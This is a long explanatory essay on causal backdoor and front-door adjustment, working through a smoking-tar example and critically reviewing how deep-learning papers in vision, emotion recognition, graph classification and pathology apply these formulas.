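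In the formula for these modules, attention weights replace P(z). Hu and colleagues present this as an advantage because the estimate adapts to each input and avoids "static representations". However, the static term they avoid is the constant that the adjustment formula produces when the scores are additive and the weights are P(z). Adding the modules raised LLaVA's score on MME-Perception, a test of visual perception, by 22.6%. This gain alone does not confirm the causal account, because adding a trainable attention layer could improve a model for many reasons.

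*Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention* (2026) makes the same substitution in its front-door component, using attention to approximate the averages. It describes direct estimation of the necessary distributions as infeasible because the data have too many dimensions.

### Clusters of scenes in emotion recognition

A dictionary of average object features mixes each object's own appearance with its surroundings. Liu and colleagues describe several attempts to keep only the surroundings. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Context De-confounded Emotion Recognition* for networks that judge a person's emotion from a photograph. They argue that the confounder is a bias in which emotions appear with which scenes in the data. For example, photographs of people among greenery nearly always have positive labels, partly because annotators expect people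 there to be happy and partly because sad people in such places are harder to find.

To check for this bias, Yang and colleagues looked at the 200 most common scene types for each of several emotions. In EMOTIC, a dataset of 34,320 people with labels for 26 emotions, about 40% of the scene types for anger appeared only in photographs with that label or only in photographs without it. For happiness, the figure was about 45%.

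The scene was the confounder, but no one had recorded it, so the researchers constructed a confounder variable from the training photographs. They masked the person in each photograph, passed the masked image through a network trained to recognise places, and grouped the feature vectors into 256 clusters. They used each cluster's average as a dictionary entry and the cluster's share of the photographs as P(z). The rest of the module follows VC R-CNN, with additive scores, the NWGM and attention.

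Adding the module to four existing networks raised their mean average precision, which measures how well they rank photographs for each emotion, by 2.7 to 3.9 points on EMOTIC. In each network, between a third and a half of the gain came from one emotion, anticipation. In the simplest network, EMOT-Net, average precision for anticipation rose from 57 to 94, while 10 of the 26 emotions got worse. Yang and colleagues attribute such losses to excessive intervention on emotions that had few examples and little confounding.

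Their ablations give a different picture from those of VC R-CNN:

| Version | EMOT-Net (%) | EmotiCon (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No module | 27.93 | 35.28 |
| Complete module | 30.88 | 39.13 |
| Overall frequencies, no attention | 30.05 | 38.53 |
| Attention, no frequencies | 30.63 | 39.05 |
| Random dictionary | 26.56 | 35.12 |

Most of the gain here remained without attention, even though the confounder term is then the same for every photograph and carries no information about a particular scene. The improvement must therefore have another source, possibly the extra learned layer that the module puts in front of the classifier, or ordinary variation between training runs. A test with a random dictionary, overall frequencies and no attention would have isolated the layer's effect, but Yang and colleagues did not report one. Removing the frequencies lowered performance by only 0.25 and 0.08 points,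 even though weighting by P(z) defines the adjustment.

Yang and colleagues also compared ways of making the dictionary. EMOT-Net scored 28.72 when the features came from a network trained to recognise objects instead of places, and 29.86 when the person was left visible in the photographs. Scene clusters were therefore more useful than these alternatives. None of the tests shows that the clusters block the backdoor path, because the training and test photographs came from the same datasets and contained the same association between scenes and emotions.

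### Sampled answers in visual commonsense reasoning

In visual commonsense reasoning, a model sees a film still and a question, then chooses one of four answers and one of four justifications for it. Zou, Jia and Bao (2025), in *Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, identified two shortcuts in this task. Correct answers often share words with the question, and some words appear often in correct answers to a given type of question. An older model, R2C, answered 36.9% of questions correctly when question and answer shared words and 31.3% when they did not. Random guessing would give 25%.

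Zou and colleagues combined both patterns into a single confounder. They drew 1,000 correct answers at random from the training set, a number they chose by hand, and encoded each as a vector of 512 numbers. These vectors are the confounder's possible values. They replaced P(z) with attention weights that depend on the image and question.

This dictionary is hard to reconcile with the backdoor criterion, because the correct answer is the outcome, not a cause of it. A sample of correct answers may reflect which words are common, but no entry represents a factor that influenced both a question and its answer.

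Their evaluation was better suited to the purpose, because they built test sets that removed the word overlap and balanced the frequent words, so a model that relied on these shortcuts would do badly. On the 1,045 questions of the text-based set, the full method raised the rate at which MSGT, a strong model, chose both the right answer and the right justification from 15.7% to 18.4%. On the 1,687 questions of the image-based set, the rate rose from 16.6% to 19.2%. On the ordinary test set it fell from 53.3% to 52.2%, a small loss that is to be expected when a method removes a shortcut that still works there.

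The dictionary alone produced less than half of this improvement. The method also adds a second training penalty, which uses mismatched images and is meant to make the model rely on the image. With the dictionary but without that penalty, MSGT scored 16.4% on the text-based set and 16.8% on the image-based set, gains of 0.7 and 0.2 points, or about seven and three questions. The dictionary had a larger effect on choosing the answer in the text-based set, where accuracy rose from 37.7% to 41.2%, but the mismatched images alone raised it to 41.9%. Zou and colleagues did not report a test with a random dictionary or one made from something other than answers, so their results do not show whether the dictionary's values were the right ones.

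### Exchanging parts between graphs

*Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification* (Sui, Lin and colleagues, 2021) applies backdoor adjustment to graph neural networks without a fixed dictionary or the NWGM. These networks process items joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. One example in the paper is predicting whether a molecule causes mutations. A group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms is a real cause, but if most mutagenic molecules in the training data also contain carbon rings, the network may learn to rely on the rings.

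The claimed confounder is the part of the graph that does not determine the label. In their diagram it is not a common cause, but it lies on the backdoor path and can block it, much like the craving for nicotine in the smoking example. Since no one has marked this part, the network learns to divide each graph itself. It gives every atom and bond a weight between 0 and 1 for the causal part, and the remainder goes to the shortcut part. Three penalties then guide the training:

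- The causal part on its own should predict the correct label.
- The shortcut part on its own should give every label the same probability.
- The causal part of one graph, combined with the shortcut part of another graph chosen at random, should still predict the first graph's label.

The random pairing serves as the backdoor adjustment. It chooses the shortcut part independently of the causal part, so shortcuts appear at their overall frequencies, as P(z) requires. The network also learns from combinations that are rare or absent in the data, which helps with the lack of overlap that is a problem for whole images. The method assumes that exchanging shortcuts leaves the label unchanged. If the ring did affect mutagenicity, training would wrongly teach the network to ignore it.

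The second penalty may also work against the goal by pushing a strong shortcut into the causal part. A shortcut predicts the label in the training data, and this penalty discourages the network from placing anything predictive in the shortcut part. This objection is an inference from the training objective, and only an experiment with a known shortcut can show how much it matters.

Sui and colleagues ran such an experiment on 8,000 artificial graphs. Each contained one of four shapes, such as a house or a cycle, attached to one of two kinds of background. The task was to name the shape. In the most biased training set, 90% of houses had a tree-like background, compared with 10% of the other shapes. The test set did not have this bias. The table gives the accuracy of three types of network, each with and without the new method.

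| Network | Unbiased training, plain | Unbiased training, new method | Biased training, plain | Biased training, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 90.9% | 95.1% | 86.0% | 93.3% |
| GIN | 96.7% | 96.9% | 89.6% | 95.3% |
| GAT | 92.7% | 96.7% | 87.6% | 92.6% |

The clearest evidence comes from GIN, whose accuracy hardly changed with the method when there was no bias to remove but rose by 5.6 points when there was. GAT gained 4.0 points without bias and 4.9 with it, so most of its improvement had little to do with confounding. Sui and colleagues also found that almost all the high weights were on the shapes they had planted. Training without the random pairing sharply reduced accuracy, but it was still higher than the plain network's.

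Of the systems described here, this one comes closest to showing that it found the right confounder, because its designers created the confounder and knew where it was. The bias was also simple, with two backgrounds clearly separate from the shapes. On real data nobody knows the correct division, and the gains were generally smaller. For mutagenic molecules, GCN's accuracy rose from 88.2% to 89.2%, but the standard deviation across test splits was more than 7 points.

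*Shift-Robust Molecular Relational Learning with Causal Substructure* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to pairs of molecules, such as a drug and a solvent. Which part of a molecule matters can depend on its partner. For example, a group of atoms that determines how well a substance dissolves in water may not matter in oil. The method therefore draws shortcut parts from other training molecules after modelling how each would interact with the same partner. The weights become P(z | partner), which is still a valid adjustment under the paper's diagram because the partner is known when the model makes a prediction.

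Lee and colleagues' method had a typical error 3% to 17% lower than the best earlier model's on eight sets of measurements of how molecules behave in solvents. They split the data at random for those tests and did not deliberately change the shortcuts. The method also did better than earlier models at predicting interactions between drugs when tested on molecules whose basic structures were not in the training data. These results are evidence that the method improves predictions on unfamiliar molecules, but they do not independently show which part of a molecule is the shortcut.

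### A confounder too large to stratify

Sometimes the proposed confounder is so large that researchers do not try to list its values. *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (Yang, Huang and Wei, 2023) studies fine-tuning, in which a network trained on one large dataset is trained further on a smaller one for a new task. The earlier training can do harm. On a dataset of bird species, 3.08% of the test images were misclassified by an ordinary fine-tuned network but classified correctly by a network trained from scratch on the birds alone. In one case, a bird feeder in the picture changed the fine-tuned network's answer, which the researchers traced to an association between feeders and another bird in the original dataset.

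One paper treats the entire original dataset as the confounder, since it shapes the network's features and also influences its predictions by a separate path. Backdoor adjustment would mean dividing this dataset into strata and making a prediction for each. The paper rejects this because the data are often unavailable and "too huge to access and stratify". Size may not be the only obstacle. If the confounder is the whole dataset, each pre-trained network was trained on only one value of it, and estimating the effect of other values would require networks trained on other datasets.

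Yang, Huang and Wei used front-door adjustment instead, but still relied on the NWGM to compute it. They acknowledged that the approximation error leaves some confounding in place. To reduce it, they added a training penalty that limits how much information about the original features reaches the classifier.

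## What front-door adjustment needs: a mediator that meets three conditions

Front-door adjustment, which Yang, Huang and Wei turned to, needs data on a mediator M instead of the confounder's values. Pearl's front-door criterion sets three conditions for the mediator, which may be one variable or several:

- M intercepts every directed path from X to Y, meaning every path whose arrows all point from X towards Y;
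- no unblocked backdoor path runs from X to M;
- X blocks every backdoor path from M to Y.

Tar meets all three conditions in the smoking diagram. The only directed path from smoking to disease, X → M → Y, passes through tar. The only backdoor path from smoking to tar is X ← U → Y ← M, which the collider Y already blocks. The only backdoor path from tar to disease is M ← X ← U → Y, and controlling for smoking blocks it.

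The data must also have overlap, so that every value of the mediator can occur with every value of X. Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024), in *The Paper of How*, write this as P(X | M) > 0. Some smokers must have no tar, and some non-smokers must have tar, perhaps from polluted air. This is hard to reconcile with the other conditions, because something besides smoking has to produce tar without causing lung disease by any other route. Polluted air probably does cause lung disease by other routes.

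When one combination is missing, it may still be possible to estimate the effect on part of the population. Suppose no non-smoker ever had tar. The risk among smokers without tar would then be the risk that smokers in general would have had if they had not smoked. In the example, that risk is 0.42, against 0.78 for smokers in general, so the effect of smoking on those who smoke would be 0.36. The effect on the whole population would remain unknown.

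### Two backdoor adjustments in a row

Khamseh derives the formula by treating each arrow on the path X → M → Y separately. No backdoor path from X to M is open, so the effect of X on M needs no adjustment:

P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x).

The effect of M on Y does need one, and X itself meets the backdoor criterion for it:

P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x' P(y | m, x') P(x').

Because X acts on Y only through M, setting X to x has the same result as setting M to the values that x produces, in the proportions in which x produces them. Chaining the two effects gives the front-door adjustment formula:

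P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_m P(m | X) Σ_x' P(Y | m, x') P(x').

The symbol x' stands for any value of X found in the population. It is separate from the value that somebody sets.

The formula needs only counts of smoking, tar and disease. For the 1,000 people in the example, these are:

| | With tar | Without tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 369 ill of 450 (0.82) | 21 ill of 50 (0.42) |
| Non-smokers | 29 ill of 50 (0.58) | 81 ill of 450 (0.18) |

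Half the population smokes, so the risk if everyone had tar is 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.70. If nobody had tar, it would be 0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.30. Smoking produces tar nine times in ten, which gives

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.66.

For not smoking, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and the result is 0.34. Backdoor adjustment produced the same figures from the trait's recorded values, but here nobody has measured the trait.

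The inner average over x' stops tar from acting as a marker for the trait. The raw risk of disease is 0.80 with tar and 0.20 without. This difference, 0.59 before rounding, overstates tar's true effect of 0.40 because people with tar are mostly smokers, and smokers mostly have the trait. Within each row of the table, the difference is exactly 0.40, because people with the same smoking habit have the trait equally often whether or not they have tar. Weighting the rows by P(x') then restores the population's mix of people with and without the trait.

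Holding smoking fixed completely blocks the path between the trait and tar, because smoking lies on the only path that connects them. This works even though smoking matches the trait for only 80% of people. Adjusting for a label of that accuracy left 74% of the bias when the goal was to estimate the effect of smoking, but there the label was used as a substitute for the trait.

Using the same x in both P(m | x) and P(y | m, x) would undo the adjustment, because Σ_m P(m | x) P(y | m, x) equals P(y | x), the ordinary prediction. A front-door calculation therefore has to combine the mediator value that one input produces with other inputs, including inputs that rarely occur with that value.

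When the relationships are linear, front-door adjustment takes two regressions, as Bellemare and colleagues explain. The first estimates how much M changes with X, and the second estimates how much Y changes with M while holding X fixed. Multiplying the two coefficients gives the effect of X on Y, which in the example is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

The same multiplication gives the effect of smoking in Khamseh's invented figures, where smokers have far less cancer than non-smokers even though smoking raises the risk. Tar raises the cancer rate from 10% to 15% among smokers and from 90% to 95% among non-smokers, or 5 points in each group. Smoking raises the chance of tar from 5% to 95%, or 90 points. It therefore raises the cancer rate by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points.

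### When a condition fails

Suppose smoking also damages the lungs directly, adding 0.1 to the risk of disease whether or not there is tar. The true effect is 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.42, but the formula still gives 0.32. The inner average mixes smokers and non-smokers in the same proportions for every value of M, so the direct damage raises both averages, 0.70 and 0.30, by 0.05 and leaves their difference unchanged.

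The figure of 0.32 is still the part of the effect that runs through tar. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) describes a result by Fulcher and colleagues showing that the formula keeps this meaning when there is a direct effect, given a different independence assumption. The figure is useful to someone studying tar, but it can mislead someone who wants the total effect. If the whole effect bypassed M, the formula would give zero. If there were no hidden trait, the raw difference in this example would equal the total effect of 0.42, so the adjustment would introduce an error of 0.10.

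A hidden confounder that reaches the mediator causes a different kind of error. Suppose the trait also makes the lungs retain tar, so that

P(M = 1 | X, U) = 0.1 + 0.6X + 0.2U.

Smoking now raises the chance of tar by 0.6, and tar raises the risk of disease by 0.4 as before, so the true effect is 0.24. Both steps of the formula overstate their part:

| | Truth | Front-door calculation |
|---|---|---|
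| Effect of smoking on tar | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Effect of tar on disease | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Effect of smoking on disease | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Smokers have more tar partly because more of them have the trait. And among people with the same smoking habit, those with tar now have the trait more often, so the formula attributes to tar some of the disease that the trait causes. The raw difference between smokers and non-smokers is 0.53, so the formula removes a little over half of the bias, but its output doesn't show that the rest remains.

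The mediator must also come before the outcome. Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, give an example in which X has no effect on Y, and the supposed mediator, M, is caused by both. X and Y are independent coin tosses, and M equals 1 with probability (1 + X + Y)/4. The probability that Y = 0 is 1/2 whether X is set to 0 or 1, but the front-door formula gives 8/15 for X = 0 and 7/15 for X = 1, which wrongly implies that X affects Y.

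Wu and Robeva proved that, of Pearl's conditions, only the interception of every directed path is indispensable. For any diagram that violates it, there is some compatible population for which the formula is wrong. The formula can sometimes be correct even when the other two conditions fail. For example, a hidden factor that influences two mediators creates a backdoor path from one of them to the outcome through the other, but the formula is still correct if M includes both.

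The replacement criterion still forbids open backdoor paths from X to M. It also requires that, with M held fixed, no open path starts with an arrow out of X and ends at Y. This criterion allows more diagrams than Pearl's version, but it still excludes the example of the tar-retaining trait, because the trait opens a backdoor path from smoking to tar.

### Common causes that somebody has measured

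A factor that affects the mediator is less of a problem if its values are in the data. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Inference with Conditional Front-Door Adjustment and Identifiable Variational Autoencoder*, take age as their example, since it may influence smoking, tar and cancer. Their conditional front-door criterion still requires M to intercept every directed path from X to Y. It then allows a set of measured variables W to help with the blocking: W must block every backdoor path from X to M, and X and W together must block every backdoor path from M to Y. The formula becomes

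P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_w P(w) Σ_m P(m | X, w) Σ_x' P(Y | m, x', w) P(x' | w).

This is front-door adjustment carried out separately in each age group, followed by an average weighted by the size of the groups.

For example, suppose half the population is old, and old age is unrelated to the trait. The chance of smoking is 0.1 + 0.4U + 0.4W, where W is 1 for the old, and the chance of tar is 0.1 + 0.6X + 0.2W. Disease depends on tar and the trait as before, so the true effect of smoking is again 0.24. The conditional formula gives exactly 0.24, while the ordinary formula, which ignores age, gives 0.26.

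This error is small because two larger ones partly cancel. Smoking appears to raise the chance of tar by 0.68 instead of 0.60, because smokers are older. Tar appears to raise the risk of disease by 0.38 instead of 0.40, because we control for smoking, which is a collider between age and the trait. Young smokers probably have the trait, since their age did not lead them to smoke, and they also have less tar. This makes tar look slightly safer than it is.

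We must still assume that, once W is held fixed, no unmeasured factor affects both the mediator and either X or Y. Recording everybody's age does not help if the hidden trait also affects tar. Overlap must now also hold within every group defined by W, so each variable added to W makes overlap harder to satisfy. *Candidate Set Size and Voting Behavior* (2026) relies on an assumption of this kind. In that study, X is the number of candidates and the mediator is a page count. The study controls for municipality to remove confounding of the mediator, and its main equations estimate only the part of the effect that passes through the mediator.

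Xu and colleagues also address mediators that nobody has measured directly. Doctors may have no record of the tar in a patient's lungs but have sputum and urine tests that reflect it. A neural network can learn a substitute for the mediator from such proxies, provided there are at least three independent ones with little noise. Xu and colleagues checked the effect estimates on artificial data generated from the diagram they had assumed, because the true effect is unknown in real datasets. The method helps measure a mediator, but a researcher must still argue that the mediator meets the conditions.

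If the common cause of X, M and Y is hidden, the effect generally cannot be recovered from X, M and Y alone. Guo, Wen and Shpitser (2026) show in *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* that two proxies of the hidden cause can make the effect recoverable for a yes-or-no treatment. They start with the conditional formula, put the hidden cause in place of W, and use the proxies to rewrite the formula in terms of observed data. The method places strict limits on what can influence the proxies. The proxies must also vary with the hidden cause in enough detail to distinguish its values, and no test on the data can establish that they do. Guo and colleagues evaluated their estimators in simulations.

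Some diagrams that seem to fail Pearl's three conditions meet them once variables are grouped. In *Front-door Reducibility*, Mao and Little (2025) call a diagram front-door reducible if the conditions hold for some group of causes that includes X, some group of mediators, and the outcome. In one of their diagrams, the standard general algorithm for causal effects expresses the joint effect of X and a second cause, K, as an integral over seven variables. Treating X and K as a single cause reduces this to the ordinary front-door formula with one mediator.

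However, the result is the effect of setting X and K together, not of setting X alone. Grouping also cannot help when the diagram contains only X, M and Y and a hidden factor affects M. It may still be possible to calculate an effect when the diagram is not reducible. In one of Mao and Little's irreducible examples, the effect formula has the same form as the conditional formula above.

### Do such mediators exist?

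Pearl and Mackenzie, in *The Book of Why*, suggested that front-door adjustment might eventually compete with randomised trials, since it removes the bias caused by confounders that nobody can observe or even name. Many statisticians and economists doubt that suitable mediators are common enough for it to do so. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, collects their objections and adds others. In a comment on Pearl's 1995 paper, Cox and Wermuth wrote that cases where one could confidently rule out a direct effect of the confounder U on the mediator "seem likely to be exceptional".

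Even the smoking example has few defenders. The statistician David Freedman objected that the gene might affect tar deposits, that smoking might cause cancer by routes other than tar, and that nobody can accurately measure tar in the lungs of living people. Imbens added that a hazardous workplace might cause both tar deposits and cancer. Such a workplace would violate the requirement that smoking block every backdoor path from tar to cancer, even if it were unrelated to who smokes.

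Pearl replied that he did not dispute Freedman's criticisms and would defer to cancer specialists on whether the diagram was accurate. That is a fair answer for a proof about diagrams, because the formula follows from the assumptions whether or not they hold for tobacco. But Imbens argued that if the method's advocates will not defend the assumptions of their favourite example, there are probably few convincing examples to find.

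Imbens also compared front-door adjustment with instrumental variables, which economists use widely. An instrument is a variable that shifts X and influences Y only through X, such as a draft lottery that changes who serves in the army. Both methods assume that one variable acts on another only through a third. With an instrument, researchers can often rely on a real lottery to rule out confounding. The corresponding front-door condition is that the mediator and the outcome have no hidden common causes, and Imbens held that no design can guarantee this.

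Bellemare and colleagues answered with a case in which something close to a lottery does determine the mediator. Uber and Lyft passengers can authorise a shared ride in return for a lower fare, and drivers believe that shared rides bring lower tips. Thrifty passengers may both authorise sharing and tip little, so the raw comparison is confounded. Passengers who authorise sharing only share if the app's algorithm finds someone nearby who is going the same way at the same time. Here X is whether the passenger authorised sharing, M is whether they actually shared, and Y is the tip.

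Bellemare and colleagues compared rides between the same places in the same two-hour period, with the full fare held fixed, to argue that chance decides the match. This matters when, for example, a baseball game ends and many unusual passengers request rides at once. The discount itself might also make passengers more generous, which would be a direct effect of authorising, but they argued that their use of the full fare rules this out. They found that sharing explained little of the difference in tips, and that most of it came from the kind of passenger who chooses to share.

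This example weakens Imbens's claim that no design can protect the mediator, since a matching algorithm can protect it at least approximately. It does not resolve his doubt about how common such cases are. Passengers who decline sharing never share, so the overlap condition fails and the estimate applies only to those who authorised sharing. Bellemare and colleagues describe a wider class of candidates, in which people choose X but something outside their control determines whether X takes effect. One is the effect of a criminal record on getting a job, where the mediator is a background check that is sometimes wrong.

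Other applications are few and vary in how convincing they are. The best known before theirs was Glynn and Kashin's study of job training, with signing up as X, enrolling as M and later earnings as Y. People who sign up but never enrol probably differ from those who do in ways that affect their earnings, and Glynn and Kashin said that the assumptions do not hold. Bellemare and colleagues report that the estimates nevertheless came close to experimental ones. *Debiased Front-Door Learners for Heterogeneous Effects* (2025) uses seat-belt use as the mediator between seat-belt laws and vehicle-occupant deaths. Such a law plausibly acts mainly through belt use, but the recorded covariates may not capture everything that influences both belt use and deaths, such as how cautiously people drive.

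Similar doubts arise when the proposed mediator is a network's internal features or a language model's chain of thought.

### How far data can test the conditions

Data on X, M and Y alone cannot test whether the conditions hold, because the front-door diagram places no restriction on the joint distribution of these three variables (Bhattacharya and Nabi, 2022, *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints*). In the example where the trait affects tar, the true effect is 0.24 and the formula gives 0.36. Another population could meet every condition and still produce exactly the same table of smoking, tar and disease, and its true effect would be 0.36.

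A fourth variable, which Bhattacharya and Nabi call an anchor, can make a test possible. The anchor Z must be associated with X without being an effect of it, and must still be associated with Y among cases with the same X and M. The test then checks whether, for each m,

Σ_x P(x | z) P(y | m, x, z)

has the same value for every z. This is an example of a Verma constraint, a restriction that a diagram with hidden variables places on the data and that ordinary tests of independence cannot detect. When the conditions hold, the expression is the risk of disease for people with anchor value z if somebody set their tar to m. An anchor that reaches disease only through smoking and tar should make no difference once tar is set.

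As an illustration, let the anchor be whether a shop near a person's home sells cheap cigarettes. Suppose this is unrelated to the trait and raises the chance of smoking from 0.4 to 0.6, with the averages in the original example unchanged. For people with tar, the expression has these values:

| | Cheap cigarettes nearby | None nearby |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Smoking also adds 0.1 to the risk directly | 0.76 | 0.74 |
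| The trait also affects tar | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Both violations produce a gap of only about 0.02, even though they cause errors of 0.10 and 0.12 in the estimated effect. A gap that small would be easy to miss in a small study. The test rejects the conditions only on strong evidence, so a bad mediator is more likely to pass when there is too little data.

Bhattacharya and Nabi ran simulations with 200 to 20,000 cases. As the samples grew, their tests quickly reached the point of accepting about 95% of valid mediators, and they accepted fewer invalid ones. With 5,000 cases, the average bias of the estimated effect was 0.04 when the test accepted a valid mediator and 0.28 when it accepted an invalid one.

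The test can also reject a good mediator. If the anchor affects the outcome directly, the expression varies with z even when front-door adjustment that includes the anchor as a measured variable would give the right answer. Passing the test is informative only under further assumptions, including that M is a mediator and that separate influences do not cancel exactly.

Bhattacharya and Nabi then applied the test to the Framingham heart study, a long-running survey of heart disease. X was smoking, the mediator was high blood pressure, Y was coronary heart disease, and the anchor was a past history of high blood pressure. They also controlled for age, sex, body mass index and earlier heart disease. The test did not reject the conditions (p = 0.5). After adjustment, they estimated that smoking raises the risk of heart disease by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.1).

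Smoking also promotes blood clots and damages the lining of the arteries, which is good reason to doubt that blood pressure carries the whole effect. If it doesn't, the test missed a direct effect, and 1.4 points is at best the share of the harm that runs through blood pressure.

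## Front-door adjustment inside image and multimodal networks

In neural networks, the mediator is usually a set of features that the network computes from the input, whereas researchers who study smoking have to find a mediator in the world and measure it. In the methods that Liu and colleagues survey, the mediator is the output of an intermediate layer, and nobody has to observe the confounder. *Deconfounded Image Captioning* (2020), an early example, uses front-door adjustment because its confounder was the pre-training dataset, which was no longer accessible.

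*Causal reasoning in typical computer vision tasks* (2023) recommends backdoor adjustment if the confounder is available and front-door adjustment otherwise. This rule omits the three conditions that the mediator must meet for front-door adjustment, and a valid mediator is no more likely to exist just because the confounder can't be measured.

### Causal Attention step by step

*Causal Attention for Vision-Language Tasks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds front-door adjustment into attention, the operation that most captioning and question-answering networks use to select information. In its example, a network trained on many captions about people riding horses is given a photograph of a person driving a horse-drawn carriage. The network connects the person with the horse and outputs "riding". The proposed confounder is common knowledge about which things go together, which influences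 both the photographs in the dataset and the words in the captions.

Attention averages the available items, giving more weight to those most similar to a query vector. Causal Attention does this twice:

1. An object detector converts the photograph into feature vectors, one for each region. These represent the input x.
2. In-sample attention averages the regions of this photograph, using a query such as the question or the caption so far. The selected features are the mediator, and the attention weights stand for P(m | x).
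3. Cross-sample attention averages the entries of a dictionary in the same way. The entries start as the centres of 500 or 1,000 clusters of region features from the whole training set. This average stands for the sum over x' in the front-door formula.
4. The network joins the two averages and computes the scores for each answer or word from them.

The second average is meant to separate things that usually appear together. If most photographs with a snowboard show a man, a captioning network may write "man" without using the region that shows the person. Combining that region with bikes, mirrors or brushes from other photographs should force the network to rely on the person.

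Running the network on every pair of m and x' would take too much computation, so Yang and colleagues average the features first and run it once. They justify this with the NWGM approximation. The earlier version of that approximation only moved the average inside the softmax, but they also move it inside the network that computes the scores, which is exact only for simple scoring functions. For example, if a score is the larger of 0 and x', and x' is 2 half the time and −2 the other half, the average score is 1 but the score of the average is 0.

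The front-door formula weights each x' by its overall frequency P(x'), but Causal Attention uses weights that depend on the current photograph. In their supplement, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that P(x') does not depend on anything, but say that without a query the average would be the same vector for every input. They add that the query can be seen as a way to increase the model's power. Under their approximation, however, the formula gives that fixed vector.

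In the smoking example, the correct weights are 0.5 for smokers and 0.5 for non-smokers. If each person's calculation instead gave a weight of 0.8 to the group that shares that person's smoking habit, the estimated effect would be 0.46. The true effect is 0.32 and the raw difference is 0.56, so 60% of the bias would remain.

Training has the same weakness as in VC R-CNN. The network computes both averages from the current photograph, and the training penalty compares its output with that photograph's label, which again favours P(Y | X). No part of the training fits P(Y | m, x') to cases in which the input actually was x'. This is an inference from the equations, and the design may still make a less biased solution easier to learn in practice.

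### Gains from Causal Attention

Yang and colleagues added the module to the captioning model Up-Down and to a Transformer, a network built from layers of attention. They also trained question-answering versions of both.

| Measure | Up-Down, plain | Up-Down, Causal Attention | Transformer, plain | Transformer, Causal Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning (CIDEr-D) | 125.3 | 128.3 | 128.5 | 131.7 |
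| Captions with an absent object | 13.5% | 10.7% | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| Accuracy of gender words | 77% | 85% | 82% | 92% |
| Accuracy of action words | 52% | 60% | 55% | 64% |
| Questions answered correctly | 65.7% | 67.3% | 69.8% | 71.3% |

The largest gains in question answering were on questions with numerical answers, where Up-Down's accuracy rose from 44.2% to 49.0%. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence of better attention, because a network has to find every relevant object to count correctly.

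Up-Down with Causal Attention has almost the same captioning score as the plain Transformer, but it mentions absent objects less often and gets more gender and action words right. This supports the claim that the module reduces bias beyond its effect on caption quality, although the two networks also differ in other ways. Comparing models with similar scores matters because a better captioning model may invent fewer objects for reasons unrelated to confounding, and the plain Transformer does invent fewer than plain Up-Down. All of these tests used data from the same sources as the training data, where removing a useful shortcut should lower accuracy slightly.

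The ablations changed the dictionary and the link between the two kinds of attention. LXMERT is a larger model, pre-trained on 9.18 million image-sentence pairs.

| Version | Captioning, Transformer (CIDEr-D) | Questions, Transformer (%) | Questions, LXMERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Causal Attention | 128.5 | 66.29 | 69.52 |
| Random starting dictionary | 129.8 | 66.56 | 69.81 |
| Separate weights for the two attentions | 130.6 | 66.94 | 70.05 |
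| Dictionary of 100 clusters | 131.1 | 67.02 | 70.12 |
| Dictionary of 500 clusters | 131.7 | 67.33 | 70.40 |

A dictionary that started from random numbers produced between a quarter and two fifths of the full gain, so starting from real features matters. But training then adjusts the entries, so they may not remain averages of real inputs, and the dictionary may end up as a general-purpose memory. Yang and colleagues did not report a version with the fixed average that the formula calls for, or one with an extra attention branch of the same size but no causal role.

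The missing comparison also matters in pathology, where researchers have adopted the same module. A scanned tissue slide is too large for a network to process whole, so the network divides it into patches and learns from a single diagnosis for the slide. Nan, Ding and colleagues (2024) argue that, without more detailed annotation, such networks have difficulty connecting the diagnosis with the patches that support it. Wu and Wang applied Causal Attention to this problem in *Causal ATTention Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification* and reported state-of-the-art results on two widely used collections of slides. They say their method has the advantage of not needing to approximate the confounder's values.

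A front-door module also gives the classifier a second summary of the slide. Two summaries computed separately can be more accurate than one because their errors partly cancel, whether or not either has a causal interpretation. A fair test would replace the module with an ordinary second branch of equal size, and an equal gain would count against the causal explanation. Defenders of front-door adjustment could reply that the test slides have to come from other hospitals, where staining and equipment no longer correlate with the same diagnoses, because removing confounding should help only there. *CausalMixNet*, a front-door method for medical images, does report higher accuracy than earlier methods both inside and outside the training domain, but that result would still need the comparison with an ordinary second branch.

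### When the input determines the mediator

Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization*, state the front-door theorem with its overlap condition, which requires every mediator value to be possible with every input. Features computed by a trained network do not meet this condition, because the network's weights are fixed and each input produces exactly one set of features. For example, the features of a carriage photograph never occur with the pixels of a snowboarding photograph, so there are no data to estimate P(Y | m, x') for that pair.

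In the smoking example, this would mean that every smoker has tar and no non-smoker does. If the other probabilities stay the same, 82% of smokers fall ill. The risk if everyone smoked is then half of 0.82 plus half of the risk among non-smokers with tar. That group has no members, so its risk could be anything from 0 to 1, and the answer could be anything from 0.41 to 0.91. The true answer is 0.70, but collecting more data would not narrow the range.

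A coarser mediator does not solve the problem, because each photograph still has only one list of objects, even though many photographs might share that list. Random noise in the features makes other combinations possible in principle, but noise small enough to leave the features useful will almost never make a carriage's features look like a snowboarder's.

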